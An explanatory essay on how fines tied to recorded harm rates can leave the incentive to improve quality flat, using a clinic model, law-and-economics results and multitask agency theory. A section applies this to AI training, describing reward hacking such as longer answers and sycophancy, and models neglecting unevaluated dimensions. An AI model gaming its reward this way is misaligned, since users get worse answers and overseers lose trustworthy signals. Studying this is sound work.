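# Why penalties tied to a measured harm rate can fail to improve quality

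## What is a measured harm rate, and why does it drift from the quality it stands for?

A measured harm rate is the share of cases that someone has recorded as ending in harm, such as infections per thousand operations or the fraction of an AI model's answers that a checker flags as dangerous. Regulators, employers and AI developers often attach penalties to such rates. They want safe care or sound answers but can rarely observe these directly, so they use the recorded rate as a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure and act on in place of the thing they want.

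A hypothetical surgical clinic handles 1,000 cases a year. Harm occurs in 40 of them, and staff record it in 20. A regulator charges $1,000 for each recorded harm, so the clinic pays $20,000. *Quality* (q) is how safely the clinic treats its patients. The *true harm rate* (h) is the share of cases in which harm occurs, here 4 percent, and it falls as quality rises. The *measured harm rate* (m) is the share in which staff record harm, here 2 percent. The *penalty schedule* is the rule that sets how much the clinic pays for a given m.

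Now suppose the clinic wants to halve its fine. It has at least three ways to do so.

| What the clinic does | Cases | True harms | Recorded harms | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Treats patients more safely | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Records a quarter of harms instead of half | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Turns away the 200 riskiest patients, who suffer half the harm | 800 | 20 | 10 | $10,000 |

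The regulator collects $10,000 in each of the last three rows, but only safer treatment has raised quality. Turning patients away lowers even the true harm rate, from 4 to 2.5 percent, although the clinic treats the remaining patients exactly as before. So the true harm rate h is also an imperfect guide to quality q, because it depends partly on who the patients are. Recording less and refusing risky patients are *substitute actions*, which lower the measured harm rate without raising quality. The *incentive to improve quality* is how much the expected fine falls when quality rises a little. This incentive can be *flat*, meaning close to zero or unresponsive to a bigger fine, even while the clinic still pays a lot in fines.

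### Why regulators settle for the record

Quality can't be measured directly, and finding the true harm rate means reviewing case files and judging each one. For *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined the medical records of 770 hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and found 299 harm events. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these and had captured 94 in their own reporting or surveillance systems. They had therefore missed 65 percent of those events, while OIG's national estimate of the missed share is 49 percent.

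OIG found that 27 percent of patients suffered harm in its first national study and 25 percent in its second, but according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, changes in the method and the patient population rule out a direct comparison. Even with reviews on this scale, it is therefore hard for a regulator to tell whether hospitals became safer between the two studies. The reviewers also judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the events in the second study. The other 57 percent would have counted towards h even if the hospitals had done everything right.

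A hospital's record of harm can drift far from the truth without anyone cheating, and most of the missing harm does not look like concealment. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that the systems captured 14 percent of harm events among patients discharged in 2008. Staff did not think the event was reportable in 61 percent of events, and in the other 25 percent they did not report a kind of event they commonly reported. For the later sample, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* traces many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

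The measured harm rate can also rise because a hospital gets better at detecting harm. If a hospital went from recording 14 percent of harm to recording 51 percent, with no change in its care, its measured rate would be more than three and a half times as high. If it were fined for each recorded event, its fines would rise by the same factor, and it would pay more because it had recorded harm more completely.

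HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed to Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* compared the falls that put residents in hospital with the falls that homes had reported. The homes with the lowest fall rates on Care Compare, the government's public comparison site, were the least likely to have reported the falls that OIG examined. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate may therefore have chosen one that failed to report many of its falls.

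### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Several people have described how a number loses its meaning once someone acts on it, and they described somewhat different things.

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing money. The economist Charles Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper he first gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they steered a monetary aggregate, a measure of the stock of money. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked.

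Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when authorities rely on it to control something. In a later encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to show they met it, so they may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the figures. For example, a regulator that has promised to halve recorded harm has a reason not to look for the clinic's missing twenty cases. Later versions of the law tend to omit this point.

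Campbell's law, named for the psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns people with something at stake. According to the law, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, relying more heavily on a social indicator for decisions increases both the pressure to corrupt it and its tendency to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". They add that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's.

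The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose article *‘Improving ratings’* (2009), first printed in 1997, is about the auditing of British universities. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had published a similar sentence in 1996.

Goodhart's remark is about a correlation, and it can be true even when nobody is behaving badly. Campbell added the motive and a second kind of damage, since the work can suffer along with the number. Strathern's sentence is about the measure alone and is the most absolute of the three. She wrote that the measure "ceases" to be good, where Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote "the more". Taken literally, her sentence implies that every penalty on a measured harm rate is useless, which is too strong. Goodhart's and Campbell's more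 qualified wording fits the problem better, because a harm record can lose some of its value under a fine and still be worth using.

Later writers often conflate the three. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on AI oversight, credits Goodhart with observing that actors optimise for a metric once they know how others assess them. That observation is closer to Campbell's law than to what Goodhart said in Sydney.

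### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate the mechanisms that these sayings combine. In their set-up, a regulator cannot observe its goal, so it acts on a measure instead, for instance by accepting only cases where the measure passes a threshold. They identify four ways the measure can diverge from the goal.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error, so the best scorers are partly lucky. If a regulator rewards the ten clinics with the fewest recorded harms this year, some of them will have made the list by luck, and their figures will probably be worse next year even if their care stays the same.

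*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a measure moves outside the range in which anyone checked it. Among clinics that record between ten and fifty harms per thousand cases, fewer recorded harms may well go with better care. But a clinic that records none may have stopped filling in the forms, or may accept only healthy patients, so the regulator can infer little about its care from the pattern among the other clinics.

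In *causal Goodhart*, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measured harm rate and quality. An infection typically enters the record through a laboratory test, so if the regulator pays for fewer tests, recorded infections fall even though just as many patients are infected.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own aims. A clinic that pays a penalty for each infection it causes can record doubtful cases as already present when the patient arrived. Manheim and Garrabrant class such incentive schemes under the "cobra effect", named after a story they call "supposed", in which the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had treated as fixed. Here, the clinic changes the share of harms that staff record, which the regulator may have assumed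 would stay at one half.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants of Goodhart's law "often occur together", and in recorded harm rates they can be hard to tell apart. The nursing homes with the lowest fall rates might have kept careless records for no particular reason, so that their ranking was largely due to chance errors, or they might have had a motive to leave falls out. The published rates are consistent with both explanations.

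One hospital in HHS OIG's sample did not report an infection because staff considered it present on admission, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days into the stay. A clinic trying to game its harm rate would make the same entry, though HHS OIG thought confusion about the rules had likely contributed to such failures.

A careful regulator can counter some of these mechanisms better than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of rational agents, calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat. Its advice is to "just use Bayes", which here means discounting a striking score by the amount of luck it probably contains. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided. Both claims can be true, because discounting corrects the regulator's estimate of how good the top clinics are but does not remove luck from the ranking. *Embedded Agency*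 says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour that ordinary data may not reveal.

David Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, thinks that both mistakes come from optimizing a fixed measure too hard, and that people can in principle avoid them by optimizing less or by revising the measure as they go. He worries more about causal errors, since caution alone does not reveal what causes what. His post leaves aside the adversarial kind. That is a large omission for a fine on recorded harm, because the party that pays the fine usually also keeps the record.

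### Penalties in the training of AI models

AI developers use similar penalties. In *reinforcement learning*, a model called the *policy* produces outputs, each output receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy towards outputs with higher rewards. A penalty is a negative reward. People cannot score every answer by hand, so developers show them two answers at a time, ask which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choice, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores. Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving too far from the model they started with, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts as part of the standard method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the human choices are noisy and give only a partial view of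 what people value. A reward model's score is therefore a proxy for a sound answer, much as the clinic's record is a proxy for safe care. If a checker flags some answers as harmful and the developer subtracts reward for each flag, the share of flagged answers is the measured harm rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a misleading proxy, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. The reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. This is called *reward hacking*, and it requires no intention to cheat, since training favours whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among its forms.

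### Quality that stays put and quality that falls

A falling measured harm rate can accompany two different failures. In one, the number improves but quality stays the same, as when a clinic records ten harms instead of twenty but still harms forty patients. Issues in Science and Technology recounts a similar case at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed the car's performance until the test was over, so the results improved although the cars were no cleaner on the road.

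In the other, which the second half of Campbell's law describes, the measured harm rate improves while quality gets worse. Imagine that the clinic's nurses stop writing up incidents and the surgeons, with no reports to discuss, stop correcting their mistakes. Recorded harms fall to ten while true harms rise to fifty.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a related mathematical distinction between a weak law and a strong one. Under the strong law, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scorers, so an even better score tends to mean a worse result on the goal. Which law holds depends on the errors in the measure. Normally distributed errors give only a very weak version, while errors that are extreme often enough, compared with the spread of the goal, give the strong one.

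An incentive that makes things worse, like the bounty on cobras, makes a better story, and people may notice the damage if, for example, injuries rise from forty patients to fifty. A penalty that leaves quality unchanged is easier to miss. The measured harm rate falls and the clinic pays less in fines, so neither the regulator nor the clinic has much reason to ask whether patients are any safer. This failure is also more puzzling, because a clinic that pays for harm would seem to have a reason to do less of it. The main question is how that reason can disappear while the fine remains.

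## When does the penalty leave the incentive to improve quality flat?

A fine on recorded harm gives a clinic a reason to do less harm only if two things are true. Better care must lower the measured harm rate, and a lower measured rate must lower what the clinic pays. Write m(q) for the measured harm rate at quality q, and P(m) for the penalty at that rate. The incentive to improve quality is then

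incentive = −P′(m) × m′(q)

P′(m) is the slope of the penalty schedule, or how much more the clinic pays when its measured rate rises slightly. m′(q) is how much the measured rate changes when quality rises slightly. It is normally negative because better care means fewer recorded harms, and the minus sign turns the product into a saving. If either factor is zero, the penalty gives the clinic no incentive to improve quality, however much the clinic pays in total.

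Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 cases a year and has a true harm rate of h = 10% × (1 − q), where quality q runs from 0 to 1. At q = 0 it harms 100 patients a year. It pays a $100 penalty for each recorded harm and, for now, records all of them. Raising q by 0.1 prevents ten harms and saves $1,000. If the improvement costs $600, even a clinic that cares only about money gains by making it.

### Thresholds and caps

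Now suppose the regulator charges a single fine of $10,000 to any clinic whose measured rate exceeds 5 percent. If the clinic raises q from 0 to 0.4, it harms 40 fewer patients and its rate falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, but it still pays $10,000. The slope of this schedule is zero everywhere except at the 5 percent line, which the clinic reaches at q = 0.5 and where it avoids the whole fine.

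So the clinic compares the cost of getting all the way to 0.5 with $10,000. If the cost is higher, the fine gives it no reason to begin. If the cost is lower, it goes to 0.5 and stops, because a clinic at 3 percent pays the same as a clinic at 5 percent, namely nothing. (Random variation in the record blurs the line somewhat.)

A cap on the penalty has a similar effect on the worst performers. Suppose the clinic pays $100 per recorded harm, up to a maximum of $4,000. It reaches the maximum at 40 harms, so going from q = 0 to q = 0.6 saves the clinic nothing, even though 60 fewer patients are harmed. A firm that can't pay more than it owns faces this kind of cap even if the law sets none.

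Thresholds also increase the reward for substitute actions. A clinic with 60 harms can leave ten off the record, reach 5 percent and save $10,000, whereas under the charge per harm the same omissions would save it $1,000. The economists Holden and Meyer list three forms of gaming: moving effort towards whatever the scheme rewards, exploiting the rules of classification, and distorting the timing of choices. A clinic that ends the year with 51 harms needs to reclassify only one to escape the fine, and a clinic just under the line in late December can postpone its riskiest operations until January.

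A clinic might also gamble. If it expects a steady 6 percent, it will pay the fine. If it can arrange its work so that its rate is equally likely to be 4 or 8 percent, it harms as many patients on average but escapes the fine half the time. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent who can add this kind of noise at no cost. It finds that when the agent is indifferent to risk and has limited liability, the employer does best with pay that rises in a straight line with output. The agent then gains nothing by gambling, which is one argument for charging per harm.

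### Harm that stays off the record

A charge per harm adds the same amount for each recorded harm, so the incentive to improve quality can disappear only if the measured rate doesn't respond to quality. Suppose the clinic records only a share s of its true harms, so that the measured rate is m = s × h(q). Let F be what the clinic would pay if every case were recorded as a harm, which is $100,000 here. The incentive is then F × s × |h′(q)|.

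With s = 0.2, raising q by 0.1 still prevents ten harms, but only two of them would have been recorded. The improvement would save the clinic $200 in penalties but cost $600, so the clinic no longer makes it.

The same algebra applies to a clinic that avoids hard cases, if s is the share of harm it still risks. If the clinic turns away the patients who would have suffered four fifths of the harm, better care can reduce its penalty only through the patients it keeps. Similarly, an AI model that declines most requests on a dangerous subject gains from better answers only on the requests it accepts. In both cases, the recorded harm rate may be accurate.

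If s is fixed, a larger fine solves the problem. At $500 per recorded harm, the clinic that records a fifth of its harm once again saves $1,000 from the same improvement. By this reasoning, if hospitals missed 49 percent of harm, as HHS OIG estimated, the fine should be about twice as large. The economist Gary Becker gave similar advice about crime. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) describes his advice as setting large fines and keeping the chance of detection small, because detection costs the state money and a larger fine need not.

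But the share s may change. In Sanchirico's example, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender when the fine is $100,000, and $2,000 when the fine is $200,000. Raising the fine to make up for a low s therefore gives the clinic more reason to lower s further.

### Why a larger fine may not help

To see how far this can go, suppose the clinic can bring the recorded share down to s by spending K ln(1/s), on staff time spent disputing entries, for instance. This cost curve means that each halving of the recorded share costs the same amount. With K = $2,000 that amount is about $1,386, whether the clinic goes from recording everything to half or from a half to a quarter. The clinic chooses s to make its total cost as small as possible:

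total cost = F h s + K ln(1/s)

Lowering s a little saves F h per unit in fines and costs K/s per unit in effort. The two balance at s = K/(F h), provided that K is smaller than F h. (Otherwise hiding isn't worth the trouble and s stays at 1.) Putting this value of s into the incentive F s |h′| gives

incentive = K |h′| / h

and F has cancelled out. Above the level at which the clinic starts to hide harm, the size of the fine makes no difference to its reason to improve.

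At a fine of $100 per recorded harm, the clinic chooses s = 0.2, so it records 20 of its 100 harms, pays $2,000 in fines and spends $3,219 on hiding. At $200, it chooses s = 0.1, records 10 harms, still pays $2,000 in fines and spends $4,605 on hiding. Raising q by 0.1 is worth $211 to the clinic in both cases. The regulator sees recorded harm fall by half after doubling the fine and may well conclude that the policy worked.

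The measured rate in this example is s × h = K/F, which does not depend on q. If the clinic improves its care, it hides less, until 20 harms are on the record again, so the regulator cannot infer quality from the record. The clinic still has a small incentive to improve, because a safer clinic spends less on hiding. This is why the response m′(q) in the opening formula has to be calculated with the clinic's hiding held constant. At the clinic's best choice of s, a small change in s alters fines and hiding costs by equal and opposite amounts, so only the direct effect of quality is left. This is an application of the envelope theorem, which Sanchirico applies to offenders who avoid detection.

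The exact cancellation depends on the logarithm, which is a convenient choice and not an estimate of any real hospital's cost of hiding. The table below shows how much the clinic saves by raising q from 0 to 0.1 under four assumptions about hiding.

| Fine per recorded harm | Hiding is impossible | Hiding costs $400 × (1/s − 1) | Hiding costs $2,000 × ln(1/s) | A flat $6,000 leaves a fifth of harm on record |
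|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 | $92 | $200 | $200 |
| $50 | $500 | $145 | $211 | $500 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $205 | $211 | $200 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $290 | $211 | $400 |

Whether the incentive grows depends on how fast s falls as the fine rises. If a 1 percent rise in the fine lowers s by less than 1 percent, the incentive still grows, though more slowly than the fine. This happens when hiding the last few harms is very expensive. If s falls by exactly 1 percent, the incentive stays flat. With the flat fee, the clinic hides nothing until the fine passes $75, then hides four fifths of its harm. Doubling the fine from $50 to $100 therefore lowers its saving from $500 to $200. The $600 improvement would need a fine of $300 to pay for itself.

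Economists who study law enforcement have found similar results. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend money to reduce their chance of being caught, and concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one because of what offenders then spend to avoid being caught. In Nussim and Tabbach's (2009) model in *Deterrence and avoidance*, heavier punishment or more enforcement need not deter crime and can even increase it, since offenders can cut their expected punishment either by offending less or by avoiding detection more. The flat fee in the table resembles the case in Stanley's (1995) *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*. A driver who has bought a radar detector can use it many times while speeding, so over some range a heavier sanction can lead to more speeding.

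The effect can depend on details of the enforcement system. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find that a higher fine for price fixing can lead a cartel to overcharge its customers more, but their model predicts this only where a leniency programme (which reduces penalties for cartel members who confess) is in force. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds that the maximum fine is still efficient when offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. Even then, tougher policies can produce fewer arrests, so a fall in arrests would not show that crime had fallen.

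A larger fine can raise the clinic's total cost without strengthening its incentive to improve quality. In Sanchirico's argument, the offender's effective sanction is the expected fine plus the cost of avoidance, and raising the fine always raises that sum, at least until the offender escapes the fine entirely. The same is true of the clinic, whose total cost rises from $5,219 to $6,605 when the fine doubles. A person deciding whether to commit one crime compares that total with the gain from the crime, so the larger fine deters. The clinic might likewise respond to the higher total by closing. But if it stays open, its choice of quality depends on how much better care changes the total, and under the logarithmic cost that change is $211 at either fine.

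Punishing hiding as well discourages a low s, but the clinic usually has more than one way to lower s. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* examines offenders with several methods of avoidance, some of which the law can't reach, and finds that deterring one method does not necessarily reduce overall avoidance or improve deterrence of the underlying crime. A clinic that faces prosecution for missing entries may start to turn away risky patients, which is often legal. Nussim and Tabbach suggest making legal alternatives more attractive, which reduces both crime and avoidance in their model. For the clinic, this would mean making safety improvements cheaper. If a subsidy cuts the cost of the improvement from $600 to $150, the clinic makes it even if doing so saves only $200 in fines.

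### Users who check less

The measured rate can also stop responding to quality even when nobody hides anything. Many products cause harm only if the user fails to catch a fault, and a user who trusts the product more may check it less. Economists call this *offsetting behaviour*.

Suppose an AI system gives a wrong answer in 10 percent of cases, and users miss a fifth of the wrong answers, so harm occurs in 2 percent of cases. The developer then halves the error rate to 5 percent. Users notice and check less, so they now miss two fifths of the wrong answers, and harm still occurs in 2 percent of cases. The algebra is the same as in the clinic example. If each harm costs users L, and they must spend k ln(1/u) on checking to reduce the share of errors they miss to u, then the harm rate settles at k/L, whatever the error rate.

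A safer clinic at least saves on hiding. When a developer makes its system safer, the savings on checking go to its users, so a fine on harm gives the developer no incentive to improve. The improvement still has value, because users spend less time checking and the developer may be able to charge more for a system that needs less of it. But that reward comes from the market, and a regulator who looks only at the harm rate would see no gain.

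*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the choice in more detail. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task if checking turns up an error. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI was wrong, so a better AI makes checking less worthwhile. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker who checks fairly well catches 58 percent of errors when the AI's error rate is 35 percent, and 40 percent when it is 17.5 percent. Undetected errors fall from 14.8 to 10.5 percent of tasks, a drop of 29 percent, while the AI's own errors fall by 50 percent. Reduced checking offsets only part of the AI's improvement, which seems a more natural expectation than harm staying exactly level.

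In their model, harm can also rise as the AI improves. Take a worker who can't spot AI errors at all and succeeds at 75 percent of tasks by hand. The worker gains 8 from each success, loses 6 from each failure, and puts in effort worth 2.5 on each task done by hand. Working by hand is therefore worth 2.0 on average. Delegating to an AI that succeeds half the time is worth 1.0, so the worker doesn't delegate. When the AI's success rate reaches 65 percent, delegating is worth 3.1 and the worker switches, because the saved effort outweighs the extra failures. The failure rate then rises from 25 to 35 percent. A developer who paid for each failure of its system would pay nothing while the AI was too poor to use, and would start paying once it was good enough for workers to over-rely on it.

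### Work that the record leaves out

So far we have treated quality as one number, but a surgeon's work has many parts, and a harm record covers only some of them. A count of infections is a poor measure of whether patients understood their options or will be able to walk well in a year. A penalty may improve the parts it covers and draw effort away from the rest.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account. A *principal*, such as an employer, pays an *agent* to do several tasks and can measure some better than others. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost C that depends on all of these efforts. The paper's example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills, and critics worry that the teacher will neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measures.

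Let effort on basic skills be task 1, and effort on higher-order thinking, which the principal cannot measure, be task 2. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for measured results is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r σ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The subscripts on C stand for second derivatives, and C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the same time and energy. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is then how much effort on task 2 falls for each unit increase in effort on task 1. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is the agent's risk aversion and σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error.

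Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8, and each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit from the unmeasured task. Even if the tests measure basic skills without error, so that the denominator is 1, the best rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If B₂ is 20 instead, the best rate is zero. If B₂ is above 20, the principal would do best to pay the teacher less for better scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures exist. They prove this for a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the value of the job. Any bonus for finishing on time shifts all of the contractor's attention to speed. Similarly, a penalty on infections gives the clinic no incentive to improve the care that infections don't reflect, and a larger penalty can make that care worse. A regulator who cannot reward the unrecorded care directly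 can still encourage it by reducing the penalty on infections, because preventing infections competes with that care for the clinic's attention.

This result requires the agent to do some good work without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a contractor on a fixed wage will spend some time on every task. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, shows how important this assumption is by comparing two versions of the model. In the first, the agent divides a fixed amount of time between two tasks. A flat wage leads to an even split, and a bonus on the measured task takes time from the other. In the second, the agent can also slack off. A flat wage then leads to no work at all, so a bonus on the measured task takes no effort away from the unmeasured one. The principal may as well ignore the unmeasured task and set the right incentive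 for the measured one.

It matters where the extra effort comes from. A penalty on infections may take nurses away from other care in a well-run but overstretched hospital, while in a negligent one it may only use time they would have spent idle. Chaigneau (2026) extends this idea to hiring, arguing that firms should choose managers who already care about the badly measured parts of the job. The firm can then attach strong incentives to the well-measured parts and rely on the managers' own preferences to protect the rest.

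### Distorted measures

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk concerns how much of the measure is outside the agent's control. Distortion concerns whether the actions that move the measure are the ones that create value. A simple version of the model represents distortion as an angle.

Let the agent take two actions, a₁ and a₂, with costs ½a₁² and ½a₂². The principal's gain is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, while the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Think of f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) as two arrows, and let θ be the angle between them. If nobody minds risk, the best bonus rate is

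b* = (‖f‖ / ‖g‖) × cos θ

where ‖f‖ and ‖g‖ are the lengths of the arrows. When the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the incentive has full strength. When they are at right angles, cos θ is zero and the principal should not use the measure at all. The best contract secures a share cos² θ of the value that would be possible with a perfect measure.

For the clinic, let a₁ be safer care and a₂ be disputing entries in the harm record. Only safer care has value, so f = (1, 0), but both improve the measured rate equally, so g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, the best bonus rate b is one half, and the contract secures half of the possible value. Despite the distortion, the incentive to provide safer care is not flat, because the clinic sets a₁ equal to b, as it would if it could not dispute entries. The principal chooses a weak incentive because a strong one would also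 pay for a lot of paperwork. A regulator that cared only about patients, and did not mind the clinic wasting its own money, could set b at 1 and get all the care it wanted.

Employers seem to consider such properties. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives (2004)* examines the contracts of car dealership managers, using indicators of how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each performance measure was. The firms appeared to base the most important bonus on the best available measure by these criteria.

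Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among N dimensions of quality, of which the developer's evaluation covers only K. The developer gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for dimensions that the evaluation covers, and
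(1 − λ)wᵢ for dimensions that it leaves out.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's goals that the agent has adopted. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into the uncovered dimensions than the developer would want, and usually less, and that overall quality suffers.

Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, the evaluation covers one of them with the correct weight of 1, λ is 0.8, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort it gets. An even split of effort would maximize total quality, but the agent puts 96 percent into the covered dimension, which leaves total quality 17 percent below the maximum. If the developer doubles the reward weight, the agent puts in 99 percent, and total quality falls to 22 percent below the maximum. Strengthening the incentive on the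 measured dimension therefore lowers total quality, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher.

Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the developer's. They say that a covered dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. That rule is wrong when the budget is fixed, because whether a dimension gets too much effort then depends on how its index compares with the others. If the evaluation in the example gives the covered dimension a weight of 0.9, its index is 0.92, but it gets about 95 percent of the effort instead of the half it should get. Wang and Huang's main theorem doesn't depend on the rule, and a developer can still use the index to see which dimensions are most at risk of neglect.

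They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run two checks per tool covers at most 36 percent of the dimensions with ten tools and 4 percent with 100. These figures count every interaction as one dimension, though many may matter little.

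Wang and Huang's claim that distortion is inevitable under any limited evaluation is harder to accept. A single overall score, which they treat as the worst case because it compresses everything into one number, is enough if it gives every dimension the right weight. In Baker's model the measure is always a single number, and there is no distortion when it weights actions in the same proportions as the goal does. Wang and Huang's proof shows only that effort shifts away from dimensions the evaluation gives no weight at all, though such omissions are common. They add that the effect weakens when an uncovered dimension improves along with a covered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

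### When the incentive survives in full

A clinic can manipulate its record heavily and still have the full incentive to improve. Compare two clinics that each harm 100 patients a year, record 20 harms and pay $2,000 in penalties. One always records a fifth of its harms. The other employs a clerk who gets 80 harms a year removed from the record, however many occur.

Now each clinic prevents ten harms. At the clinic that records a fifth of its harms, recorded harms fall from 20 to 18, which saves it $200. At the clinic with the clerk, they fall from 20 to 10, which saves it $1,000, as much as if it had recorded every harm. The improvement costs $600, so it saves more than it costs only at the second clinic. A regulator could not have told the two clinics apart from their records beforehand, because both showed 20 harms.

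The clerk's clinic has a measured rate of m = h(q) − z, where z is the amount the clerk removes. Its incentive to improve is F × |h′(q)|, which does not contain z. A larger fine may lead the clinic to hire a second clerk, but it also raises the incentive to improve in full proportion. This holds only if the substitute action subtracts from the measured rate rather than multiplying it, and does not make better care more expensive, as it would if the clerk were a nurse taken off the ward. The fine must also be linear, since otherwise removing harms from the record could move the clinic onto a flat part of the schedule. Even then, the incentive disappears once the record is empty. If the clerk can remove 80 of 100 harms, the clinic saves nothing by preventing more than 20.

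Real under-recording is probably closer to a share of events than to a fixed number. HHS OIG found that staff commonly think certain kinds of events aren't reportable, and such staff will miss more of these events when more occur. If they miss them out of confusion, the share they record won't fall when the fine goes up, so a larger fine can make up for the missed events. If the clinic chooses the share, a larger fine can't be relied on to do this. A regulator can't tell from the record alone which is happening, but it could raise the fine and have reviewers check a sample of case files before and after to see whether clinics have begun to miss more events.

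## How does measurement noise weaken the incentive?

Even if a clinic records every harm, its measured harm rate depends partly on luck. Two clinics that treat patients equally well will rarely harm the same number in a given year, and if recorded harm is fined, the unlucky one pays more. Whether this randomness weakens the incentive to improve quality depends on the penalty schedule and on whether the regulator corrects the figures for luck before using them.

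### How much of a good score is luck

To model regressional Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant add random noise to the true value. For harm rates this gives

m = h + e

where e is an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with h. Suppose true harm rates vary between clinics around an average of A. To guess h from m, the regulator can use the straight line that fits best. Its slope is the covariance of h and m divided by the variance of m. Because e is unrelated to h, the covariance is just Var(h), while the variance of m is Var(h) + Var(e). So

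expected h = A + w × (m − A), where w = Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(e))

The slope w is the *reliability weight*, the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between clinics. The formula is exact when h and e are both normally distributed, but it can be inaccurate when extreme errors are common.

Suppose the average clinic harms 20 patients per 1,000, true rates have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 4. The weight is then 0.2. A clinic that records 15 harms per 1,000 appears to have five fewer than average, but the regulator should expect its true rate to be 19 and attribute the other four to luck. If care stays the same, the clinic will on average record 19 next year. If harms strike patients independently, a clinic needs about 4,900 cases to get its noise variance down to 4. With 1,000 cases, the variance is nearly 20 and the weight is about 0.05.

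Real scores fall back in the same way. *Volatility in School Test Scores* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) followed the North Carolina elementary schools that ranked in the top tenth for fifth-grade mathematics gains in 1997. That year these schools were 0.453 standard deviations ahead of the average school, but two years later their lead was 0.115. Some of them may really have got worse, but a prediction that discounted for noise was much closer to the later results. The schools it placed in the top tenth had an expected lead of 0.180 and an actual lead of 0.160.

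### Which fines survive the noise

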